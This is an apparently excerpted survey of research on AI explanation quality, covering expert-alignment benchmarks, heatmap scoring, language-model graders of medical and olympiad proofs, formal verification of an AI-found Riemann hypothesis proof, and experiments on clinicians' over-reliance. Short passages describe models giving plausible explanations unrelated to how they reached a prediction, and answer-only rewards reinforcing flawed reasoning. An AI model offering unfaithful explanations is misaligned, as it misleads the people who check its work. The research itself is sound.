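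The developers found no consistent association between expert alignment and accuracy. On supernovae with the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 0.85 for alignment but identified the right type only 24% of the time, so most of its explanations supported a wrong answer. Alignment can be high when the answer is wrong because the criteria describe the kind of evidence an astronomer would use, and a model can cite such evidence for the wrong type. GPT-5-mini once gave full marks to a claim that fading at all wavelengths supported a particular type of supernova. The experts would have given half marks, because many short-lived events fade this way.

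#### What six models and four prompts can show

One test for an association is whether a model's explanations are better on the cases it gets right. With 100 cases per task, the developers calculate an 86% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30 but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.20, so they could have missed weak associations.

Low accuracy makes any association between good explanations and correct predictions harder to find. Half of the sepsis patients were high-risk, so random guesses would be right half the time. With the plain prompt, the models were right about 62% of the time. A model that could identify the right answer for 24% of the patients and guessed at random for the rest would have the same accuracy, and about 60% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. Even a perfect measure of explanation quality would then correlate only weakly with accuracy.

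Another test is whether more accurate models write better-aligned explanations, but six models are very few for such a comparison. For the plain prompt, the published averages give correlations between accuracy and alignment of 0.65 for supernovae, 0.50 for cardiac arrest and −0.92 for sepsis. With six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the first two are not evidence of an association. The sepsis correlation is significant, but the six accuracies lie between 59% and 65%, too close together to rank the models reliably. With seven tasks and four prompts, one or two significant correlations could also arise by chance. Using four prompts does not make up for the small number of models, because every prompt goes to the same models about the same cases.

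The cardiac task labels patients "yes" if they soon had at least three abnormal vital signs, such as heart rate and blood oxygen, within two minutes, even if they did not have a cardiac arrest. But the criteria describe what a cardiologist would look for before an arrest, so an explanation could follow them closely and still support the wrong label.

The results show that a high alignment score did not guarantee a right answer for these models and tasks. They are too limited to support the developers' stronger conclusion that alignment and correctness are largely independent in current models.

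#### Checking the scoring

PhD students in machine learning, who were among the developers, did the step-by-step checks. They had met the experts and learned from them how to judge the explanations. They rated the splitting 94% accurate, the filtering and grouping 87%, and the final scoring 92% on a sample of 35 explanations, counting partly correct outputs as half right. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.72 for splitting but about 0.40 for the other two steps, slightly below the lowest kappa between physicians who graded GPT-4V.

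The experts took part in interviews instead. They agreed with most of the scores, especially for simple descriptions such as a rapid rise in brightness. But the surgeon found explanations that mentioned tissue not present in the image, which step 2 should have removed. The sepsis expert also said that diagnosis in practice is more flexible than fixed scoring rules.

Scores also depend on which language model applies the criteria. For the same mass-map explanations by GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5-mini gave an average of 0.90, a small Gemini model 0.75 and a small Qwen model 0.65. The developers emphasise that the best and worst models stayed largely the same across judges. On the mass-map task, however, the GPT and Gemini judges each ranked a model from their own family first.

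### A study that found a correlation

Jia, Frank and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for images in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*. They trained seven neural networks to identify 200 bird species, and again to recognise kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer. They made heatmaps with four methods and compared them with a box drawn around each bird or, for the trees, with pixels that experts had selected. The score was the probability that a random pixel inside the marked region had a higher heatmap value than one outside it, so 0.5 is chance.

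Across the seven networks, the correlation between accuracy and this score was 0.52–0.75 for birds and 0.67–0.79 for trees, depending on which of four heatmap methods was used. All eight correlations were positive, but with seven networks a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, and only the highest one clearly does. The highest bird correlation also depends heavily on AlexNet, which identified 49.5% of the birds correctly, while the other networks identified 61–77%. Without AlexNet, that correlation falls from 0.75 to 0.15.

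Jia and colleagues also compared each network at 50 stages of training. Accuracy and explanation quality usually rose together, with correlations of up to 0.97. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, since any two things that improve during training will be correlated.

They then tested whether combining accuracy with explanation quality helps to choose between training stages of a tree classifier when there are few validation images. The best combination improved test accuracy by less than one percentage point for six of the seven networks and not at all for the other.

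The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. Jia and colleagues trained their networks for the task, and a network that ignores the bird will struggle to tell 200 species apart. Their score is higher when the heatmap falls on the bird, even if the network uses the wrong feature. T-FIX tests general-purpose models on tasks they often fail, and scores the content of their explanations. A model can give textbook reasons from general knowledge without being able to read a heart trace.

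### Scoring heatmaps by overlap

There are two common ways to compare a heatmap with a region that people marked. Intersection over union, or IoU, first turns the heatmap into a region by keeping only the pixels above a threshold:

IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

If a radiologist marks 100 pixels and the heatmap highlights 80, of which 60 are inside the marked region, the IoU is 60 / 120 = 0.5. The other measure is the hit rate, which *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes as how often the highest-scoring point falls inside the marked region. Heatmaps that highlight only a small but relevant part of a large marked region can have a perfect hit rate and a low IoU.

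Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, applied these measures to medical images. Two radiologists marked the reference regions for ten findings. According to *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), three other radiologists marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven heatmap methods did worse than the radiologists. Saporta and colleagues found that the gap between Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient method, and the radiologists was largest for small findings and those with complex shapes. Their IoU results covered only cases in which the network had correctly detected the finding, so the heatmaps often overlapped poorly with the reference regions even when the prediction was correct.

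Chapagai and colleagues obtained similar results in 2026 with the same radiologist benchmark. The highest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the reference region for 57.5% of findings with one network and 38.1% with the other, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

Any such score can partly reflect the region's size and usual position. The better network had a hit rate of 96% for enlarged hearts at the original hospital, but an enlarged heart is big and always in much the same place. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) therefore compares each predicted box with a box of the same size in a different position. The displaced box's score is not evidence that anyone located the disease, so the paper corrects for it, and it applies the same correction to radiologists' boxes.

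#### Accurate networks that look elsewhere

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Explanation Alignment*, averaged overlap scores over whole datasets to find networks that are right for the wrong reasons. They trained one network to detect smiles using photographs in which nearly all the smiling people had black hair and nearly all the others were blond. It was 93.6% accurate on similar photographs, but the highest point of its heatmap was never on the mouth. When hair colour no longer correlated with smiling, its accuracy fell to 66.2%.

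A low score did not always mean that a network had learned a bad rule. A network trained on balanced photographs was 92.4% accurate on balanced test images, yet its heatmap's highest point was on the mouth in only 26.3% of them. Cheeks and eyes also change when people smile. Bang and colleagues trained three more networks on the balanced photographs and compared their heatmaps with several parts of the face. All three were 92–93% accurate. One had its highest point on the mouth in 84% of images, another in 39%, and the third in 0.2%. The third network's highest point was usually on the nose, so it would have failed a benchmark that counted only the mouth as correct.

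Across 195 networks trained on everyday photographs, Bang and colleagues found accurate networks with low alignment and less accurate ones with high alignment. Average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so scores from different heatmap methods are not comparable.

### Language models as judges of medical reasoning

T-FIX applies general criteria to every case in a task. Zhou and colleagues instead had ten medical experts write the reasoning steps for each of 500 questions, in a benchmark called MedThink-Bench. This takes more work at the start, but the steps can then serve for any number of models. For each expert step, a language model judges whether the tested model's rationale supports it:

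reasoning score = expert steps that the rationale supports / all expert steps

Experts also graded the rationales of 12 models. When the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was given the written steps, its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.68–0.87, depending on the model tested. This grading took 52 minutes and cost about $0.80. Without the steps, the correlations fell to 0.01–0.27, and the judge rated every model between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' ratings ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. The judge was therefore useful for applying the experts' standard but could not replace it.

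Zhou and colleagues also counted the judge's errors, treating the experts as correct. On average, 84.9% of what it accepted was right (its precision), and it accepted 83.9% of what it should have (its recall). F1, which combines the two, averaged 0.843. In one false acceptance, the judge gave credit for a tentative line of reasoning that the tested model later rejected. In one false rejection, it marked key information as missing when the experts thought the essential elements were there. Scores also varied with the choice of judge. For one set of rationales, larger judges gave average scores of 0.52–0.55, while three small ones gave 0.70–0.89.

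F1 is not corrected for chance. If experts accept 76% of a model's steps, a judge that accepts every step has an F1 of 0.86. Experts gave MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, an average rating of 0.76, and GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.91 when judging its rationales, so the improvement over accepting every step may be small for that model. It would be larger for models with weaker rationales. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites an audit of 21 judge models in which simple agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa, which corrects for chance. It also cites evidence that judges agree more when a grade is broken into yes-or-no questions, as in MedThink-Bench.

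On this benchmark, accuracy correlated moderately with reasoning scores, at 0.44 when experts graded the reasoning and 0.46 when the judge did. But o3, the most accurate model at 69.2%, had a lower reasoning score than MedGemma-27B, which was only 38.4% accurate. Zhou and colleagues suggest that some wrong answers contain partly valid reasoning and some right answers rest on flawed reasoning. The scoring rule may contribute to the mismatch, because it counts the expert steps a rationale covers and deducts nothing for false statements, so a long rationale that mentions every consideration can score higher than a short, sound argument. T-FIX has the opposite bias, because it averages over the claims a model makes and doesn't penalize omissions.

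### Agreement with experts is not faithfulness

These scores don't test whether an explanation describes how the model reached its prediction. A model could predict sepsis only because a doctor had ordered a blood culture, then write an explanation about temperature and heart rate. T-FIX would give that explanation full marks if the readings were in the record and met the criterion. To find the problem, a tester would have to remove the order from the record and see whether the prediction changed.

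Heatmaps are computed from the model, so their overlap scores are more closely related to its behaviour. Yet plain gradients and Grad-CAM scored very differently on the same networks. A heatmap outside the marked region may mean that the network uses a shortcut, that the heatmap is unfaithful, or that the network has found a real pattern that nobody marked. The written criteria for mass maps may also miss real patterns, because cosmologists do not yet fully know which features of a map reveal how much matter a universe contains.

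## Mathematics: right answers, valid proofs and understanding

Physicians who grade a rationale often disagree, and none of them has a complete account of the disease. Mathematics comes closer than other fields to avoiding both problems. A program can compare a final answer with the correct one. Each step of a solution either follows from the earlier steps or does not, and trained readers who disagree about a step can usually settle the matter by argument. Correct steps show why the answer is true, but checking them does not establish whether they are faithful, meaning that they describe how the model found the answer.

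### Two errors that cancel

A straight fence is 30 metres long and has a post every 3 metres, including one at each end. Someone has painted posts 4 to 7. How many posts are still unpainted? An invented solution runs as follows:

1. The fence has 30 / 3 = 10 posts.
2. The painter has done 7 − 4 = 3 of them.
3. So 10 − 3 = 7 posts are unpainted.

The answer is right, but steps 1 and 2 each miss one post. The fence has 11 posts, and the painter has done four. The errors cancel in the subtraction.

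More questions of the same kind would not expose the mistake. The method gives the right answer for any length of fence and any single painted stretch, because both counts are one too low and the errors cancel. It fails if the painter has painted two separate stretches. For posts 2 to 3 and 6 to 8, the method gives 10 − 1 − 2 = 7, but the right answer is 6. A tester would have to think of that case to find the error, but someone who reads the steps can see it without the case.

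### Rewarding answers or rewarding steps

If a developer trains a model by rewarding correct final answers, the fence solution earns the full reward and training reinforces both errors. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared this approach with feedback on each step, using school-level word problems. The two approaches led to similar rates of wrong final answers, and rewarding answers required less human labelling. Getting correct steps as well required either feedback on the steps or a reward model (a second model that scores solutions) whose scores resembled that feedback.

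They also measured how often solutions with the right answer contained reasoning errors. Compared with the best earlier results, their methods reduced this rate from 14.0% to 3.4% and the rate of wrong final answers from 16.8% to 12.7%. The reasoning improved much more than the final-answer accuracy did.

Harder problems can leave more room for guessing. Suppose a question asks for the largest *C* such that *a*² + *b*² ≥ *C*·*ab* for all positive *a* and *b*. Trying *a* = *b* = 1 shows that *C* cannot exceed 2, and 2 is the right answer. But one case does not prove that the inequality always holds with *C* = 2. The solver still needs to prove that, for example by using the fact that (*a* − *b*)² is never negative.

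*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduced IneqMath, a benchmark of olympiad-level inequality problems with short answers. One language model judged the final answer, and four others looked for particular flaws in the steps, such as generalising from a special case or leaving a logical gap. A solution passed only if it satisfied all five judges. Even leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, passed less than 10% of the time, and scores were up to 65.5 percentage points lower than when only the answer was judged. This standard is strict, because a single gap fails a solution even when a reader could easily fill it. As with GPT-4V's medical rationales, the failure rate depends on which flaws count.

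### Separate tests for answers and proofs

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes IMO-Bench, a Google DeepMind benchmark that tests answers and proofs on separate sets of problems. It has 400 problems with short answers and 60 that require a full proof, all at or near the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students. Experts altered the short-answer problems to make memorised solutions less useful, for example by changing numbers or adding irrelevant details. The changes lowered every model's score.

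The table shows results from August and September 2025, in per cent. Human experts graded the proofs, and the proof scores are the percentage of available marks they awarded.

| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold)** | 80.0 | 89.0 | 65.7 |
| **Grok 4** | 73.1 | 46.7 | 18.6 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 68.2 | 55.2 | 17.6 |
| **GPT-5** | 65.6 | 59.0 | 20.0 |
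| **o3** | 61.1 | 54.8 | 20.5 |
| **DeepSeek R1** | 60.8 | 29.0 | 3.8 |

A model's answer and proof scores come from different problems, so the gap between them does not show how often its correct answers had bad arguments. Comparing models is more informative, and in two pairs the answer scores were a poor guide to which model wrote better proofs. DeepSeek R1 and o3 were almost equal on short answers, but o3 earned nearly twice as many marks on the basic proofs. Grok 4 beat GPT-5 on answers but did worse on both sets of proofs.

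Models have improved greatly since then. NVIDIA's Nemotron system, which uses openly available models and writes its proofs in ordinary language, entered the 2026 IMO. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that official graders gave the system 30 of 42 marks, one more than a gold medal required, with full marks on four problems and one mark on each of the other two. A year earlier, the best open model in IMO-Bench had earned 7.1% of the marks for advanced proofs. Comparing the two results gives only a rough measure of progress, because the problems differ and Nemotron used an elaborate search, generating about 707 million tokens (pieces of text) to find its six proofs.

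### Marking a proof from 0 to 7

An IMO problem is worth seven marks, which a marking scheme usually divides among the steps of a known solution. Research teams interpret the scale differently, as two sets of instructions show. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) wrote one set, in *REFGRADER*, for a language model.

| Mark | Mahdavi and colleagues | IMO-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| **7** | Perfect | Complete and rigorous |
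| **6** | Negligible issues | Almost correct, with minor errors |
| **5** | One small flaw | Left to the grader |
| **4** | Substantial progress | Left to the grader |
| **3** | Partial progress | Left to the grader |
| **2** | Minor progress | Left to the grader |
| **1** | Trace of understanding | Mostly incorrect, with some relevant results |
| **0** | No progress | Completely incorrect or irrelevant |

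The highest and lowest grades are fairly clear, but partial credit for an unfinished argument is harder to decide. A grader has to judge whether the approach could have worked and how much remained to be done, which can be hard even for someone who knows a different solution. When Mahdavi and colleagues marked 90 proofs themselves, they used only four grades because they expected human graders to be less consistent on the full scale.

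In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how closely experts agree when grading proofs. They made 48 flawed proofs by planting errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with the errors designed to lower the mark by a chosen amount. Two experts gave the same mark to 58% of these proofs. Their marks differed by at most one point for 85% and at most two for 94%.

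The researchers summarised this agreement with a weighted kappa, in which a difference of *d* marks counts as *d*²/49 of a full disagreement. A disagreement between 0 and 7 therefore counts 49 times as much as one between 5 and 6. The experts' weighted kappa was 0.76.

#### Language models as graders

Checking short answers is easy to automate. In IMO-Bench, a program built on Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 791 of 800 answers. Marking proofs is much harder to automate. When Mahdavi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark proofs from two 2025 olympiads, it came within one mark of the human grade only 32% of the time. Always giving the most common mark would have come that close 56% of the time. The model gave too many marks to proofs that deserved 4 or less and was more accurate on better ones, so it would have done well if it had only needed to separate correct proofs from incorrect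 ones.

Ospanov and colleagues found that newer models still fell short of expert agreement. Even with a correct solution and a marking scheme, none of the 14 models they tested on the 48 proofs reached a weighted kappa of 0.70, a level that some researchers consider acceptable for automated scoring in education. Without that help, the best model reached 0.53. The errors went in both directions. With one standard prompt, and taking the most common mark from 16 attempts, Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.15 marks too many on average, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview 1.38 too many and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.62 too few.

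The researchers also tried having a model defend each possible mark and then judge which defence was fairest. This raised Gemini's weighted kappa from 0.46 with the best earlier prompt to 0.63. DeepSeek, the best grader of the four models compared, stayed at 0.66. The study used only six problems, and a subtle error planted in a correct proof may be harder to find than the errors models make on their own.

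In a real competition, the Nemotron system's own graders gave its proofs about 32 marks, and a separate panel of language models gave roughly the same total. The official score was 30, and the whole difference came from the two problems on which the official graders gave one mark each. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models share a blind spot. Agreement between model graders is therefore weak evidence that a proof is right, even when neither panel has seen the other's marks.

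### Proofs that a computer checks

A formal proof avoids disputes over marks. Its author writes the theorem and every step in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

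The kernel does not check whether the formal theorem means what people think it means. A valid formal proof could show that the fence has 10 posts if its author defined "post" in a way that excluded the last one. Discussing the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician James Maynard similarly warned that people need to make sure Lean has verified the statement they care about. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reprints his warning.

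The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are the inputs for which its value is 0. These zeros determine how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows a smooth formula. According to the hypothesis, all the zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper.

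The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several kernels accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a further check of the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results on which the main theorems depend. These definitions and results use only Lean's three standard axioms.

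On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that the compact version proves the same theorems.

### What the Riemann proof explains

By the end of November, mathematicians could describe the outline of the argument much better than its core. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three parts:

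1. Certain weighted sums over the primes, after subtracting their expected size, stay below *x*^(1/2 + 9ε). Here ε can be as small as one likes, and the bound holds throughout ranges from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2) for arbitrarily large *Y*.
2. A zero to the right of the line would make such a sum break the bound somewhere in those ranges, so no such zero exists.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left either.

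Parts 2 and 3 are well understood, and the difficulty is in proving the bound. The proof uses very long chains of theta lifts, a construction from number theory, with about √*x* links in each chain. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide with the help of AI models. It shows how the hypothesis follows from a bound of this kind and reduces the bound to 13 simpler claims, but it does not fully prove any of the 13, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those.

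Several mathematicians have said that the proof does not yet explain the result. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł as saying that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that "this doesn't answer it at all". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Neither remark is an objection to the proof's validity. A proof can establish a theorem without giving people a reason they can grasp, just as the length of a shadow can establish a flagpole's height without explaining it.

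By contrast, Alessandro Masullo can explain his rival proof, but nobody has yet established that it is valid. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, it is a draft of about 900 pages, written without AI, that mathematicians are still working through. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considered the draft credible and without major gaps. He called it "completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof without fully understanding it.

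#### Whether a checked proof is enough

Interviewers had asked mathematicians this question before the proof existed, using the example of an AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean with a proof nobody could understand. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises the answers in Japanese. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, thought that such a proof would be a great achievement if several kernels confirmed it, and that researchers could then study it piece by piece. Ken Ono pointed out that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the hypothesis. Their results require only that the hypothesis be true, so a valid proof would establish them even if nobody understood it.

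Mathematicians already rely on results in this way. Yang (2026) notes in *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough* that they routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not checked themselves. The difference is that someone else has usually understood those proofs and can answer questions about them.

Other mathematicians told the interviewers that they would want more. Jordan Ellenberg would not count an enormous, unreadable Lean proof as a proof for his own purposes. Alex Kontorovich does mathematics to understand, and would ask how a long machine proof worked. Yang gives a practical reason for wanting to understand. Suppose software has verified that a plan for public services is the cheapest one that meets certain requirements, but some residents would have to wait far too long. The proof is valid, but it does not establish that the requirements were the right ones. To improve the plan,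 people need to know what it took into account and what would happen if the requirements changed.

The two sides mostly want different things from a proof. Verification is enough for someone who needs the theorem as a step in another argument, but someone who hoped to learn new methods gains much less from it, especially since most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. Daniel Litt, another interviewee, distinguished a proof that is merely badly explained from one too complex for anybody to read in a lifetime. Many mathematicians will try to decipher the first kind, and AI can help them.

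In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Within two weeks, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked it. The original paper had 49 pages, and Radziwiłł later said he had summarised the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Jonathan Keating, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, said the proof used many ideas people had already toyed with but had not put together.

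The four-colour theorem, a less encouraging example, states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Its proof relies on a computer to check a large number of cases. In the same set of interviews, Terence Tao said that mathematicians still have no conceptually clear proof of it.

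## Experiments on how experts respond to right and wrong explanations

A doctor who receives an AI diagnosis with a heatmap or a few sentences of explanation may spend less than a minute deciding whether to accept it. Developers hope that explanations help with this decision, because a doctor who sees a bad explanation should suspect that the advice may be bad too. Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept wrong advice.

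### Separating the advice from the explanation

In these experiments, researchers separately vary whether the advice is right and whether the explanation is right. They record what the expert decides, because an expert may call a heatmap nonsense and still accept the diagnosis that came with it, which a questionnaire about trust could miss.

Decisions on right and wrong advice need separate counts. Suppose a case has only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects wrong advice gets it right. If *s* is the share of advice that is right, an explanation has this effect:

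change in accuracy = *s* × (change in acceptance of right advice) − (1 − *s*) × (change in acceptance of wrong advice)

When 75% of the advice is right (*s* = 0.75), an explanation that makes people accept all advice 10 percentage points more often raises accuracy by 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 points, even though nobody has become better at spotting mistakes. A similar pattern appeared in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment where the advice was also right 75% of the time. Between the plainest and most detailed presentations of the advice, each point gained in following right advice came with a loss of 0.88 points in rejecting wrong advice.

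### Chest X-rays with heatmaps, text or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied 85 people trained to read chest X-rays, from medical students to doctors training as radiologists. An AI system suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants answered whether the finding was "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". Each participant read 80 X-rays, 20 with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The same network produced all the advice, but the researchers told participants that each set came from a different AI so that their opinion of one would not affect their opinion of the next.

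Three experienced radiologists decided whether each suggestion was right and rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct information it contained. An explanation of a wrong suggestion could get a high rating, for example if it accurately described a cloudy patch that looked like pneumonia but had another cause. The researchers chose cases with a wide spread of ratings and divided the explanations into a higher-rated and a lower-rated half. The ratings concern facts about the X-ray, so they do not measure faithfulness.

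The table gives the main differences in percentage points. The last two rows each pool two combinations.

| Advice and explanation | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|
| **Right advice, worse explanation** | With text, accuracy was 6.6 higher than with heatmaps and 5.7 higher than with both |
| **Wrong advice, better explanation** | With text, participants were 10.1 more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation |
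| **Wrong advice, all explanations** | With text, accuracy was 6.2 lower than with heatmaps and 7.3 lower than with both |
| **Right advice with a better explanation, or wrong with a worse one** | With both, accuracy was 6.3 higher than with no explanation, 7.1 higher than with text and 4.5 higher than with heatmaps |
| **Right advice with a worse explanation, or wrong with a better one** | Accuracy was 4.9 lower with heatmaps than with no explanation, and 3.9 lower with both (*p* = 0.06) |

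Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly, because gains on some cases offset losses on others. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they had text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Agreeing more often helped them when the advice was right but poorly explained, and harmed them when it was wrong. Adding a heatmap to the text reduced this over-reliance.

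Some of these differences were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Combining text and heatmaps still had a significant benefit when the quality of the explanation matched the advice. The size of that benefit is less clear, because the paper gives the gain over no explanation as 6.3 points in one place and 4.3 in another.

Participants were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They liked text explanations best and heatmaps least, and they judged the AI to be 17% less accurate with heatmaps than with text, although the network was the same.

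### Heatmaps that expose a bad rule

In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians explanations that should have exposed an AI model's shortcut. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the design. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read about real patients with respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which gave clinicians good reason to reject the model.

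Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how far the models changed that, in percentage points.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. The data are compatible with anything from a further accuracy loss of about 3 points to a recovery of about 7, which would still have left accuracy below the starting level. According to The Hospitalist, most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions patients did not have. Jabbour said the team had meant the heatmaps to be obviously wrong and had expected participants to notice.

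These clinicians were not radiologists and took part through an online survey, so they may not have understood what a heatmap shows. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, poor heatmaps did seem to help people reject wrong advice. But the researchers asked participants after each X-ray how useful the explanation had been, partly to make them engage with it, and a busy doctor may not look as closely.

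Specialists may also gain little from heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not significant.

### Right advice with a misleading explanation

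A bad explanation can also lead people to reject right advice. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues tested this in *Explanations considered harmful* with 22 master's students in artificial intelligence, who are not domain experts in the sense used here. The students solved 19 logic puzzles with the help of a simulated ChatGPT. Its answer was right for 13 puzzles, seven with a good explanation and six with a misleading one. In one puzzle, it correctly picked "flowers" as the odd one out but said the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

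The students were less accurate on the puzzles with misleading explanations. A randomly chosen accuracy score with good explanations had a 79% chance of being higher than one with misleading explanations. The students' confidence did not differ significantly between the two, so they probably did not notice that the explanations were misleading. Accuracy fell the most among the weakest students.

Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the students were satisfied with the explanation and did not check the answer. That is hard to reconcile with the result, because the answer was correct and students who accepted it unchecked would have been right. The good and the misleading explanations also came with different puzzles, so differences in puzzle difficulty may explain some of the gap. The last row of the X-ray table is better evidence about clinicians, although it combines misleading explanations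 of right advice with convincing explanations of wrong advice.

### Which quality of an explanation changes trust

An expert could object to an explanation because it describes the model badly or because it conflicts with medical knowledge. Han and colleagues separated these reasons in their 2023 experiment with 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. Participants saw a highlighted chest X-ray and a faithfulness score, both invented, and the researchers told them that every model was 97% accurate. They then rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

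| Change in the explanation | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| **Highlight on the diseased region instead of elsewhere, high faithfulness score** | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| **The same change, low faithfulness score** | +1.11 | 0.00 |
| **High faithfulness score instead of low, highlight on the diseased region** | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| **The same change, highlight elsewhere** | +0.11 | +0.09 |

Only the first two changes among doctors were statistically significant, so the doctors' trust depended mainly on whether the highlight agreed with what they knew. Faithfulness may still have had some effect, since the increase of 0.82 would have been significant in a single test (*p* = 0.0026), but it was not significant after a correction for 36 tests. Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople rely on faithfulness instead, but that claim has weaker support because it rests mainly on one significant difference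 in a task with butterflies.

A doctor who judges explanations this way would approve a pneumonia classifier that relied on a metal marker if an unfaithful heatmap highlighted the lungs. But the experiment measured how willing the doctors were to recommend a model. They did not use its advice to diagnose anyone, so their answers do not show how often they would have accepted a wrong diagnosis.

### Fraud analysts at work

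In the fraud-review experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, explanations did not improve professional analysts' decisions. The design shows why an earlier study had reached a more favourable conclusion. The researchers gave the three analysts 500 purchases in each of seven conditions and measured the revenue lost to mistakes, weighing each mistake by its cost to the merchant. With the values they chose, the share of revenue lost was:

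(0.8 × value of genuine purchases declined + 3 × value of fraudulent purchases approved) / (4 × value of all genuine purchases)

Declining a genuine $100 purchase costs $80, because some customers will not pay another way or come back. Approving a fraudulent one costs $300, which includes the risk of attracting more fraud. The researchers assumed that a senior colleague would always decide correctly but take another ten minutes.

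In the last five conditions, the analysts saw six features presented as the most important to the model. Three conditions used real explanation methods. Of the other two, one showed features chosen at random and the other showed useless features, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per purchase | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchase data only** | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% |
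| **Data and the model's risk score** | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% |
| **Data, score and SHAP** | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% |
| **Data, score and TreeInterpreter** | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% |
| **Data, score and LIME** | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% |
| **Data, score and random features** | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% |
| **Data, score and irrelevant features** | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% |

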